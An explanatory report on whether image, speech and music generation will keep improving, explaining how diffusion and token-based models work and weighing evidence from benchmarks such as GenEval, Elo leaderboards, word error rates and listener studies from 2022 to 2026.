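# Will image and audio generation keep improving rapidly? The case for continued progress and the case for a ceiling

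## What is in dispute, and how do these models work?

Image and audio generation uses generative models, which are programs that learn from large collections of examples, to make new pictures, speech and music. A user types a prompt, which is a request in ordinary words, and the model returns a picture or a recording. The technology reached a wide public in 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 that April, Google presented Imagen in May, and later that year anyone with a good graphics card could download and alter Stable Diffusion. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its models alone. The output has improved a great deal since 2022, and people who follow the field disagree about whether it will keep improving.

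Requests for a horse riding an astronaut give a sense of how image generation has changed. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Horse rides astronaut*, showed four attempts by Imagen that all failed, although the same model drew astronauts riding horses very well. In April 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Every rider is in the right place. The model also added an unrequested road sign with the words "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS" and gave the astronaut oddly prehensile toes.

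This is an anecdote rather than a test, because a critic picked the four failures and someone thought the later picture worth sharing. The request had also become famous by then, so developers may have trained on it. Marcus therefore tried new wording in 2025. He reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 still failed the original request four times out of four, and that ChatGPT could not put a tree on top of a monkey. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro* reported that, by the end of that year, both models in its title drew the horse on the astronaut when the prompt specified in capital letters which was the rider. OpenAI's previous model failed on the same prompt.

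People draw two forecasts from records like this. The continued-progress view is that generative models will keep gaining new capabilities at roughly the pace of the years since 2022. It is wrong if the best models of 2028 or 2029 still fail most of the requests that the best models fail now. The ceiling view is that core capability is close to a limit, or will improve much more slowly from here. It is wrong if models learn to handle today's hard requests about as quickly as they did the horse and the astronaut. Testing either view requires a list of requests fixed in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a list of five prompts, agreed with a sceptical reader in June 2022, of which a model had to get three right within three years. The best model of June 2022 managed none of the five, and ChatGPT's image model managed all of them in June 2025.

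In 2022, both camps thought the main problem was how the models interpreted prompts. A Google scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, had got Imagen to draw the horse on top by rewording the prompt, and Marcus concluded that the model could draw the scene but could not reliably get from the sentence to the picture. Astral Codex Ten guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems. Marcus thought the solution was a system that builds the meaning of a sentence from its parts and syntax, which nobody knew how to make. The result of the bet counted against the stronger forms of that pessimism but did not settle the argument, since the 2025 winner still made mistakes on a harder prompt with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key.

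Another version of the ceiling view is not pessimistic about the models. Wang, an image researcher at the design company Lovart, argues in the late-2025 essay *The Turning Point in Image Generation* that the field is running out of tasks. Most of the core ones are largely solved, and the rest may be "not difficult enough" to drive another breakthrough. Yet Wang sees no diminishing returns from more data and computing power, and expects the remaining weaknesses to disappear soon. "Ceiling" can therefore mean either that the method cannot fix what is still wrong or that little is left to fix. Today's failures should persist if the first is true but not if the second is, so evidence against one can support the other.

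### Four things called progress

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "progress", which covers at least four things. Fidelity is how real or well made an output looks or sounds, regardless of the prompt. Prompt alignment is how fully the output includes what the user asked for. Correctness on requests that need reasoning is whether the model works out what to draw when the prompt does not spell it out, such as where the hands of a watch stand at twenty past three or how a stack of blocks rests. The fourth is speed, price and control, meaning how long a picture takes, what it costs, and how precisely a user can edit it.

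An image can easily have high fidelity and contain the requested object but still get a detail of the prompt wrong. Marcus asked Imagen 4 for a watch showing 3:20, and complained that the models did dreadfully with any time other than 10:10, the usual one in advertisements.

The case for a ceiling looks strongest on fidelity. In One Useful Thing's *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, images from one prompt, an otter using wifi on a plane, go from melted fur at the start of 2022 to excellent photorealism in 2025, and Wang calls generated images virtually indistinguishable from real ones. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes basic prompt following as largely saturated too, meaning that the usual tests no longer separate the best models. Models still have trouble with requests for several distinct people or a specific composition, according to TWIML AI's *Why Image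 Generation Needs More Than Bigger Models with Fatih Porikli* (2026), a podcast episode with a Qualcomm executive whose team works on those problems.

Image models do less well on correctness. Li and colleagues scored 18 models on 1,000 prompts, using an automatic judge they had trained on the ratings of 80 art-school annotators. Most of the team were at Alibaba, which makes one of the models tested. The best model, GPT Image 2, scored about 65 overall, and no model reached 44 on physical logic, anatomical fidelity, animals, or contact between objects. Anatomy and animals are arguably matters of fidelity, so progress on fidelity also looks less complete to a trained eye than to a casual one. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) had image models write out their reasoning inside a picture. Text-only language models did far better on the same tasks, and the image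 models often made mistakes even where every character was clearly legible. Sharper drawing helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

The ceiling view usually allows for tangential progress, meaning gains in speed, price, resolution, formats or editing that do not extend what a model can depict or compose correctly. OpenAI's September 2026 release, with sharper detail, better editing and up to half the waiting time, is mostly of this kind. Falling prices therefore do not contradict the ceiling view. The continued-progress view is about new capabilities, and there may be plenty left to gain in correctness, so it is compatible with a photorealistic portrait from 2024 that nobody could improve on.

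Cheaper computation can improve results even without a change in the model. Under Astral Codex Ten's bet, a prompt counted as solved if at least one of ten pictures was right. A model with a 10% chance of getting a scene right on each independent try would pass about 65% of the time. If the same money bought twenty tries, it would pass about 88% of the time, though someone would still have to pick out the good picture. Cheaper computation can also allow more work before the drawing starts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* describes how that model reasons about a request and can search the web before producing an image.

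Test scores can also obscure the distinction. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a review of the field, that evaluations often overestimate progress because they give more weight to how a picture looks than to whether its structure and its causes and effects make sense.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most image generators of the past few years have been diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Luma AI, describes a typical one in enough detail to follow how it makes a picture.

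The first step is compression. A 512 by 512 picture has 262,144 pixels, each with three colour values, and most of that detail is redundant. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses the picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Developers train the two networks together to make the rebuilt picture match the original. In Chickering and colleagues' setup, the latent ends up as 32 by 32 cells, each representing a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The model handles each cell as one unit of data, called a token, so the whole picture is 1,024 tokens. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach and colleagues, 2021) introduced this arrangement because training a powerful diffusion model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU-days.

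Next comes the network that removes noise. Its modern form is flow matching, which has largely replaced the original diffusion recipe. Take a latent from the training set, $x_0$, and a grid of pure random noise, $\varepsilon$. Draw a straight line between them and pick a point on it, at a position $t$ between 0 (the picture) and 1 (the noise). The network sees only that half-noisy point, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$, and it has to predict the velocity along the line, which is the direction and distance from picture to noise. *SteerFlow* (2026) and *h-Flow* (2026), two papers on image editing, set out the same objective in slightly different notation:

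$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\varepsilon-x_0)\big\rVert^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pictures, noises and values of $t$. Suppose one number in the grid has a clean value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25. The network receives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The sampler can use that prediction to recover the clean value, 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

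Generation takes many steps because many different pictures could lie behind the same noise, and the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of them all. From pure noise, that average is a blur, and a single subtraction would produce only that blur. So the sampler takes a small step, which settles a little of the picture, then runs the network again and repeats. Chickering and colleagues use 50 steps, after which the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Each step is another run of the network, so a method that needs fewer steps makes generation faster and cheaper.

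A text encoder, which is a language model, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that the image network uses. *ABRA* uses Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest image network in the study. Using a better language model as the encoder is one way to improve the images.

With a text encoder alone, pictures tend to follow the prompt only loosely, so most systems add guidance. During training, Chickering and colleagues dropped the caption one time in ten, so the same network also learned to predict a velocity without a prompt. At each step, the sampler takes the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt and multiplies it by the guidance strength, a number above 1. Higher guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but moves them further from the range of pictures in the training data. Some apparent differences between models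 therefore come from this setting. Chickering and colleagues tuned it separately for every model and every measure of quality, and found that larger and longer-trained models needed less guidance.

### Pictures and sound as a sequence of tokens

An autoregressive model, like a chatbot, produces its output one piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces before it. To work this way, it needs the picture as a sequence of symbols from a fixed list. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains the usual method. An encoder again produces a grid of latent numbers, but each cell is then replaced with the number of its nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of standard patches. This gives a grid of whole numbers, or tokens, $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and a second network learns the probability of each one given the earlier ones, $p(c)=\prod_i p(c_i\mid c_{<i})$. To generate an image, the model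 picks the tokens in order, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

This method is attractive because words and picture patches can sit in one sequence, so a single network handles both. *Knowledge Visualization* (2026) describes a recent shift towards such shared models. However, generation is sequential, which Shirvani notes can be slow and hard to scale to high resolution, and the plain version of the model cannot revise an early patch. Some models combine the two methods. Outsiders have to guess in part which method the leading commercial systems use, because their makers publish little about it. Wu and colleagues label their own account of these systems "A Speculative Reading".

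Sound goes through much the same process. A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, commonly 24,000 a second for speech and 44,100 for music. An audio codec, which is an autoencoder for sound, reduces this list to a series of frames, perhaps 75 a second. One codebook entry per frame would describe the sound too crudely, so the codec typically uses several codebooks in turn. The first gives a rough match, the second encodes the error left by the first, and the third encodes the error that remains. With eight codebooks, that makes 600 tokens a second. An autoregressive model can then produce speech or music token by token, or a diffusion model can work directly on the codec's latent numbers, as it does with pictures.

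Audio differs from images mainly in length. At 600 tokens a second, a three-minute song is 108,000 tokens, about a hundred times as many as the 512-pixel picture above. This is partly why it is hard to keep a verse consistent with a chorus two minutes earlier.

### Loss, parameters and FLOPs

Arguments about whether progress will continue use three quantities. Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts; the image networks in *ABRA* have between 60 million and 2 billion. Training loss is the average error that training reduces. For flow matching, it is the formula above, and for an autoregressive model, it measures how low a probability the model gave the true next token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOPs is the usual measure of how much computing a training run used.

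A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token. Training a 2-billion-parameter network on 400 billion image tokens, or roughly 390 million pictures of the size above, therefore takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The runs in *ABRA* range from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many such runs, that predicts the loss from model size, amount of data and compute.

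A diffusion model's loss cannot reach zero, because many pictures could have produced the same noisy grid and even a perfect network could not recover the original exactly. This minimum loss does not limit how good the pictures can look. A network that reached it could, with small enough steps, generate new pictures as varied and realistic as its training data.

Chickering and colleagues point out that a low loss also doesn't guarantee good pictures. The link between loss and correctness is even weaker, because the loss counts all 1,024 tokens equally, while only a handful determine whether a watch shows 3:20 or 10:10. The loss can therefore fall a lot without the watch being fixed, and fixing the watch may hardly change the loss.

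## How much has image generation improved since 2022?

Training loss is a poor guide to the quality of the finished pictures, so the evidence of progress comes mostly from measuring how often pictures contain what the user asked for and how often people prefer one model's picture to another's. Both measures show a very large gain since 2022, although its size depends a good deal on who or what judges the pictures.

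### From DALL-E 2 to GPT Image 2.6

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion appeared between April and August 2022. DALL-E 2 could repaint part of an existing picture as well as generate a new one. Imagen used a large language model to process the prompt, and Google's researchers found that enlarging this language model helped more than enlarging the image network. Stable Diffusion worked on compressed representations of images, which let it run on a home computer.

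In July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion with an image network about three times as large as its predecessors'. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 that September. It was trained on long, machine-written captions instead of the short and often wrong ones on the web, and ChatGPT expanded each request before the model generated an image. This practice, called prompt rewriting, later became common. Midjourney v6, released in December 2023, made pictures that looked much more like photographs than those of earlier versions. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 adopted flow matching and the transformer, the type of network that language models use, and were noticeably better at spelling short pieces of text.

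A bigger change came in March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. The image generator, which developers know as GPT Image 1, could use earlier parts of a conversation, follow the look of an uploaded picture and write several lines of legible text. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana, in August 2025. It kept a person or object recognisable through repeated edits. That November, Nano Banana Pro added reasoning and web search, which made it useful for diagrams.

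GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, followed in April 2026. According to *A New Top Banana* (2026), a blog post from Duke University rather than OpenAI, the model plans the position and spacing of objects before it draws anything, so that they don't run into each other, and also works out the spelling of any text.

Releases since then have been more modest. OpenAI said ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September, brought more natural lighting and richer textures. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) advertised short animations, more precise editing and 50% faster generation. It also reported usage of 4 billion images a week, up from 3 billion two months earlier.

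### Counting correct pictures

GenEval, a test from 2023, gives the longest record of whether models draw what the prompt describes. Its 553 short prompts are of six kinds: one object; two objects; an object in a given colour; two to four of the same object; one object above, below or beside another; and two objects, each in a given colour. Developers have reported GenEval scores for Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and many other models.

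A program scores the images using an object detector, a network trained to find and outline everyday things in photographs, to look for the objects in the prompt. To check a colour, the program masks the background and passes the object to CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. To check a position, it compares the coordinates of the boxes the detector drew around the two objects, and allows only limited overlap between them. It will therefore probably mark a correct picture of a suitcase under a table as wrong, because the two boxes overlap heavily. Even so, when GenEval was new, its results matched human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the human judges all agreed.

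Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Meta, checked in *GenEval 2* whether this was still true. They generated a picture for every prompt with eight models, and a second set from rewritten prompts for the six models whose developers had trained them with prompt rewriting. Three people judged each picture, giving 23,226 annotations (553 prompts × 14 sets of pictures × 3 judges). The judges answered separately whether the picture matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, so that an ugly but correct picture would still count as correct. The scores below are the percentage of prompts that each model got right.

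| Model | GenEval's automatic score | Human score | Human score with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| SD 3-medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| SD 3.5-large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

The failure rate, as judged by people, fell from 57.5% with SD 2.1 (December 2022) to 6.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (August 2025). GenEval's automatic score rose by only 31 points between those two models, while the human score rose by 51. The automatic score also placed Gemini six points behind Qwen-Image, although people rated Gemini slightly ahead. Gemini's automatic score was 17.7 points below its human score, a much larger gap than the 2 or 3 points by which papers that use GenEval usually report beating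 the previous best model.

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. They attribute it to the detector and CLIP staying the same while the pictures changed, so that both now judge images unlike those they were trained on. But much of the gap could appear even if the automatic judge they form had not got worse. Suppose it is wrong about 15% of good pictures and 15% of bad ones, whichever model made them, which is close to its 17% disagreement with people when the test was new. SD 2.1's human score of 42.5 would then come out as 0.85 × 42.5 + 0.15 × 57.5 = 44.8, exactly what GenEval reported. The errors nearly cancel because SD 2.1 made many bad pictures, and the judge accepts some of them by mistake. Gemini made hardly any bad pictures, so its 93.1 would come out as 80.2, about 13 points too low. On this assumption, unfamiliar pictures need to explain only the other 5 points.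 Any test with an imperfect automatic judge is likely to underrate the best models in the same way as they approach a perfect score.

As the last column of the table shows, rewriting the prompts raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 73.1 to 95.3 without any change to the image model, which dates from August 2024. The model could evidently draw most of these scenes already but needed more detailed prompts, much as Neyshabur had found with Imagen and the horse. With rewriting, only 1.4 points separate it from Gemini. GenEval has therefore been nearly saturated since the summer of 2024, so it can't measure how much models have improved since then. Its prompts are also very easy by current standards. On the harder set that Kamath and colleagues wrote as a replacement, the best model got only 35.8% of the prompts entirely right.

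### Blind votes and Elo ratings

Votes between pairs of pictures have no maximum score, unlike tests that use a fixed list of prompts. Two large leaderboards collect such votes. On Arena, a public voting site, a user types a prompt, two unnamed models each generate a picture, and the user picks the better one. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the other leaderboard. It chooses two models at random and gives them one of its own prompts, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

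The results appear as Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A's picture is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model ten-to-one odds of winning. Arena chooses the ratings that make the predicted win rates match the votes as closely as possible.

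In August 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported a gain of 79 points over the company's previous model, MAI-Image-2.5. Putting 79 into the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−79/400)), or about 0.61, so people would prefer the new model's picture about 61% of the time. For prompts involving text, Microsoft AI reported a gain of 91 points, which corresponds to 63%. The other leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, has the same two models only 45 points apart, which corresponds to 56%. Both boards show an improvement, but its size varies with the prompts and the voters.

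OpenAI led both boards in late 2026. Arena (2026) listed this order for art prompts on November 29:

1. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, 1,422
2. GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, 1,418
3. GPT-Image-2.5 Flare, 1,391
4. MAI-Image-2.7, 1,376
5. GPT-Image-2, 1,375

GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst is OpenAI's version for precise editing, and Flare is its faster version. The top two models on Arena are practically level, since a four-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes. Arena ran the 2.6 model at its medium setting. DALL-E 3, which was the best model at following prompts in 2023, ranked 82nd out of 88. Artificial Analysis, whose leaderboard included releases only through September, ranked GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first, followed by Flare, GPT Image 2, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and MAI-Image-2.6.

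The same board rates models from every year since 2022 on a single scale, so we can measure how much the leaders have improved. The last column below applies the Elo formula to each leader and its predecessor.

| Period ending | Highest-rated model released by then | Rating | Expected share of votes against the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | – |
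| December 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 87% |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 915 | 56% |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1,105 | 75% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 | 63% |

Over the whole period, the formula implies that people would choose GPT Image 2.5 over DALL-E 2 about 98% of the time. The pace was very uneven. The top rating rose by only 41 points in 2024, which on its own could reasonably have suggested that image models were levelling off. It rose by 190 points in 2025, after OpenAI and Google had built image generation into their language models. The 2023 jump is probably somewhat too large, because the board includes neither Imagen nor any 2022 version of Midjourney. The last row covers only nine months.

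### What a rating leaves out

An Elo rating has no absolute meaning. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model would leave its predictions unchanged. Artificial Analysis rated GPT Image 2 at 1,339 earlier in 2026 and at 1,171 on a later board, but the model's lead over GPT Image 1.5 hardly changed, going from 74 points to 66. The later board lists FLUX.2 [dev] at exactly 1,000 with no margin of error, so the other ratings are apparently set relative to it.

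This also makes percentages of a rating meaningless. Arena describes the best open-weight model, Qwen-Image-2.1, as having 86% of the leader's score. If every rating were 1,000 points higher, that figure would be about 92%, even though the votes would be the same. Under the formula, a voter would choose the leader's picture over Qwen's about three times out of four.

Comparing ratings from different dates is risky for the same reason, but it can give a rough idea. In December 2025 an OpenAI model led LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), as Arena's board was then known, with 1,264. In the last week of November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 had entered the overall board in eleventh place with 1,296, so the previous December's top rating would no longer reach the top ten. On Artificial Analysis's single scale, December's leader, GPT Image 1.5, had similarly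 fallen to ninth by September.

Differences between ratings can shift too, particularly just after a release. In April 2026, Arena announced a rating of 1,512 for GPT Image 2. This put it a record 242 points ahead of the runner-up, Nano Banana 2, enough to win 80% of votes between the two. By May 25, the lead was down to 117 points, or 66% of votes, according to a copy of the board in DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026). Nano Banana 2's rating had barely moved. GPT Image 2 had received more votes, possibly for a different mix of prompts, and its launch rating had been much too high. Developers and news reports tend to quote launch ratings, so comparing these over time can make progress look faster than it was.

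A harder problem is that a single vote combines everything the voter cares about. IT之家 notes in its weekly ranking that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and don't test absolute ability. Bagel, an open-weight model from ByteDance, shows how far preference and ability can diverge. Human judges in the GenEval audit marked 87.7% of its pictures correct, against 77.0% for SD 3.5-large and 73.1% for FLUX.1-dev. On Arena's art board, it ranks last of 88 models, behind both of those models. Art prompts probably exaggerate the effect, since voters there care more about style, but a high rating isn't proof that a model follows instructions well. A rise in the ratings could come from better composition, closer adherence to the prompt or just a look that voters like, and the rating doesn't distinguish between them.

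### Tasks that the old tests never included

People now use image models for things nobody would have asked for in 2022, and neither ratings nor GenEval scores measure this kind of progress. GenEval has no prompts with lettering, arithmetic or an uploaded photograph. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECHO, a method for finding what a fixed test leaves out by looking at what users do. The researchers collected social media posts in which people showed new kinds of prompts for GPT-4o's image generator and commented on the results, then curated more than 35,000 prompts from these posts.

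The collection includes tasks that existing tests lacked. One is to redraw a product label in another language, which requires translating the words, fitting them into the space and leaving the rest of the packaging unchanged. Another is to make a receipt with a specified total, which requires inventing prices that add up to it. GenEval's object detector could confirm that a picture contains a bottle, but it can't check the translation or the sum.

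Ge and colleagues also found that their prompts separated the best models from the rest more clearly than existing tests did. That fits the GenEval audit, in which models from 2024 and 2025 score almost the same when given rewritten prompts. Much of the difference between them seems to lie in tasks that GenEval never covered. Users complained about shifted colours, faces that no longer looked like the same person and changes to a picture's structure, so the researchers designed automatic measures for these faults.

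However, prompts from social media are not a fair sample of what people want. People post what is new or striking and are less likely to post about an ordinary request that failed. These posts were also all about GPT-4o, so the prompts probably favour what it did well.

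## How much have speech and music generation improved since 2022?

Computers could already read text aloud quite well in 2022, and short clips of copied voices have since become very hard to tell from real ones. Music generation was further behind and has changed more. No computer could generate a song worth hearing then. OpenAI's Jukebox, from 2020, came closest. It made whole songs with singing, but as Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans recount in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), the sound quality was low and sampling took hours.

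### Copying a voice

In September 2022, Google researchers published AudioLM, which continued a recording much as a chatbot continues a text. From three seconds of speech, it predicted coarse tokens, which mostly determined the words, and then finer tokens for the voice and the acoustics of the room. Listeners asked to tell real continuations from generated ones were right 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But AudioLM took no text input, so users could not choose what the voice said.

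Microsoft's VALL-E added the text in January 2023. Its developers trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech, and it could read out a sentence in the voice of a three-second sample. It also dropped or garbled words more often than a person would. Developers measure such mistakes with the word error rate. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated recording, and a program compares the transcript with the text that the model was supposed to read. If the text has $N$ words, and the transcript has $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing words and $I$ extra ones, then

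$$\text{word error rate}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Word error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes generated speech. One wrong word and one missing word in a 20-word sentence give a rate of 10%. The recogniser makes mistakes of its own, so even real recordings score around 2%. VALL-E scored about 6%. By mid-2024, ByteDance's Seed-TTS scored 2.2% on another set of English sentences, for which real recordings scored 2.1%. This measure can therefore show almost no further improvement. It also ignores expression, so a flat voice that pronounces everything clearly can get an excellent score.

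The usual measure of how natural a voice sounds is the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. VALL-E's copies scored about 4.4 for similarity to the original speaker, compared with 4.5 for real recordings of the same speakers. Scores from different tests are hard to compare because people rate a voice partly against the others they have just heard. The measure can also show little further improvement once generated speech scores about as well as real speech.

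Much of the visible progress since then has been in how generated speech is delivered. In September 2024, Google's NotebookLM began turning documents into long conversations between two presenters. In 2025, OpenAI and ElevenLabs released speech models that follow instructions about tone, such as whispering or sounding sympathetic.

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether people can recognise a cloned voice. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners took a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified generated voices only about 60% of the time. Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human. With equal numbers of each, listeners would be right 52% of the time (the average of 42% for clones and 62% for real voices). They more easily spotted generated voices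 that weren't copied from a real person, judging 41% of them to be human. Both experiments used short recordings, and people would probably have more evidence to judge by in a long conversation with a clone.

### From half a minute to whole songs

MusicLM, which Google published in January 2023, extended AudioLM's method to music and let the user describe the piece in words. A few months later, Meta's MusicGen did something similar with open weights. Neither could sing a user's lyrics. Songs with proper vocals came in 2024 from two start-ups, Suno and Udio, which published no technical reports.

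The table draws mainly on Modrzejewski and colleagues, the investment research firm Contrary Research (for the dates of Suno's versions), and *Introducing v6*, an announcement by Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026).

| Released | System | Length | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | MusicLM | up to 5 minutes | Music from a written description |
| June 2023 | MusicGen | 30 seconds at a time | Open weights |
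| March 2024 | Suno v3 | about 2 minutes | Songs with vocals |
| April 2024 | Udio v1 | 30 seconds at a time | Songs that users extend step by step |
| November 2024 | Suno v4 | about 4 minutes | More expressive voices |
| January 2025 | YuE | up to 5 minutes | Full songs from lyrics, with open weights |
| May 2025 | Suno v4.5 | up to 8 minutes | More consistency over a long song |
| September 2025 | Suno v5 | – | Better song structure; voices and instruments that carry over between songs |
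| September 2026 | Suno v6 | – | Editing a section or a single lyric by describing the change |

Singing is harder to generate than instrumental music because the words have to fit the melody, the voice has to stay the same, and the accompaniment has to belong to the same song throughout. Open models were poor at the words until recently. In tests on 192 song requests, *YuE2* (2026) reports a phoneme error rate of 36% for the original YuE, which means a recogniser got about a third of the speech sounds wrong. Its successor YuE2, released in September 2026, scored 8%, and Suno v4.5 scored 6%.

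Song length depends a good deal on how many tokens the model has to predict. A three-minute song takes 108,000 tokens with a typical codec, but YuE2's language model predicts only 4,500, or 25 per second of audio. It first writes a score in a simple text notation, with the melody, chords, key, tempo and sections, and then predicts the tokens, which represent a rough version of the performance. A flow-matching stage uses the score and all the tokens at once to produce the detailed sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues call this a planner-renderer design, and several of the systems that companies described in 2026 use some form of it. *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a model that plans only the vocal melody before generating the song.

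The YuE2 paper compares songs that the same model generated with and without a written score. Experts preferred the song with a score in 49.3% of comparisons and the song without one in 34.6%, and had no preference in the rest. Planning with a score therefore helps overall, but experts judged the song without one to be at least as good in about half the comparisons.

These gains didn't require a new kind of generative model. Every basic method in the systems that Modrzejewski and colleagues reviewed was known by 2023. Later systems differ in their tokens, planning stages, training on listeners' preferences, size and data, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Three years of large gains from existing methods are awkward evidence for the ceiling view, because they show that the lack of a new method doesn't by itself mean that progress is about to stop.

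### Measuring music

For several years, researchers compared music models mainly by Fréchet audio distance. It requires a separate network that turns a piece of sound into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers compute the average embedding $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ (a covariance matrix) for a collection of real recordings, $r$, and for a collection of generated ones, $g$. The distance is

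$$d=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

and lower is better. If the embedding were a single number, this would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With averages of 5 and 6 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the distance would be 1 + 1 = 2.

The result describes a whole collection rather than any one song, and it depends on which network is used. The traditional choice, VGGish, processes about one second of audio at a time, so it cannot detect whether a chorus repeats.

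Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, compared this measure with people's choices. They generated 500 pieces with each of 12 models, then took a subset of 100 descriptions, each combining three tags such as genre and mood. For every description, they paired each model's clip with every other model's and with a human-made track from Jamendo, a site for independent musicians. More than 2,500 people made 15,600 comparisons, choosing the clip they preferred in half of them and the clip that better fitted the description in the other half.

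Suno v3.5, from mid-2024, ranked first on both questions. On preference, Suno v3, Suno v3.5 and Udio all ranked above the human-made tracks. If the researchers' estimates of each entrant's strength add up to zero, as is usual for this method, people would choose Suno v3.5 over the human music about two times in three. But the clips lasted only ten seconds and had no vocals, and the researchers cut longer tracks to their loudest, most energetic part. The listeners were all between 18 and 34. The study is good evidence that by 2024 generated music sounded well produced, but not that people would rather listen to a whole generated song than a human-made one.

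The automatic scores often didn't match listeners' judgments. With VGGish, AudioLDM 2 Music had a distance of 1.24 and Suno v3.5 had a worse 1.60, but listeners ranked Suno first of the 12 models and AudioLDM 2 Music eleventh. Distances based on CLAP, a network trained to match sound with text, were much more consistent with listeners' choices when CLAP's training data included music.

Researchers now also evaluate songs with networks trained on human ratings. This creates another problem when developers use the same network to train a music model, because the model's score may then overstate its quality. In the YuE2 team's tests, the open-weight song model HeartMuLa got the highest score of any system on SongEval, one such network, which HeartMuLa's developers had used to select training examples. On SongBench, another such network that they had not reported using, HeartMuLa scored below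 YuE2 and most of the commercial systems.

### How much better the newest songs are

Blind votes avoid some of these problems, and music has leaderboards that use them, much like those for images. *Music Arena* (2025) describes a public leaderboard where only some systems can generate vocals, so the site has to choose models that can handle each prompt. Artificial Analysis keeps separate leaderboards for songs and instrumental music.

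*Qwen-Music Technical Report* reproduces a song leaderboard that gives Suno V4.5 an Elo score of 1,087, V5 a score of 1,095, and V5.5, released in March 2026, a score of 1,170. These scores imply that people would choose V5 over V4.5 only 51% of the time, but V5.5 over V5 61% of the time. Udio's v1.5 Allegro scored 968, so people would choose Suno V5.5 over it about three times in four.

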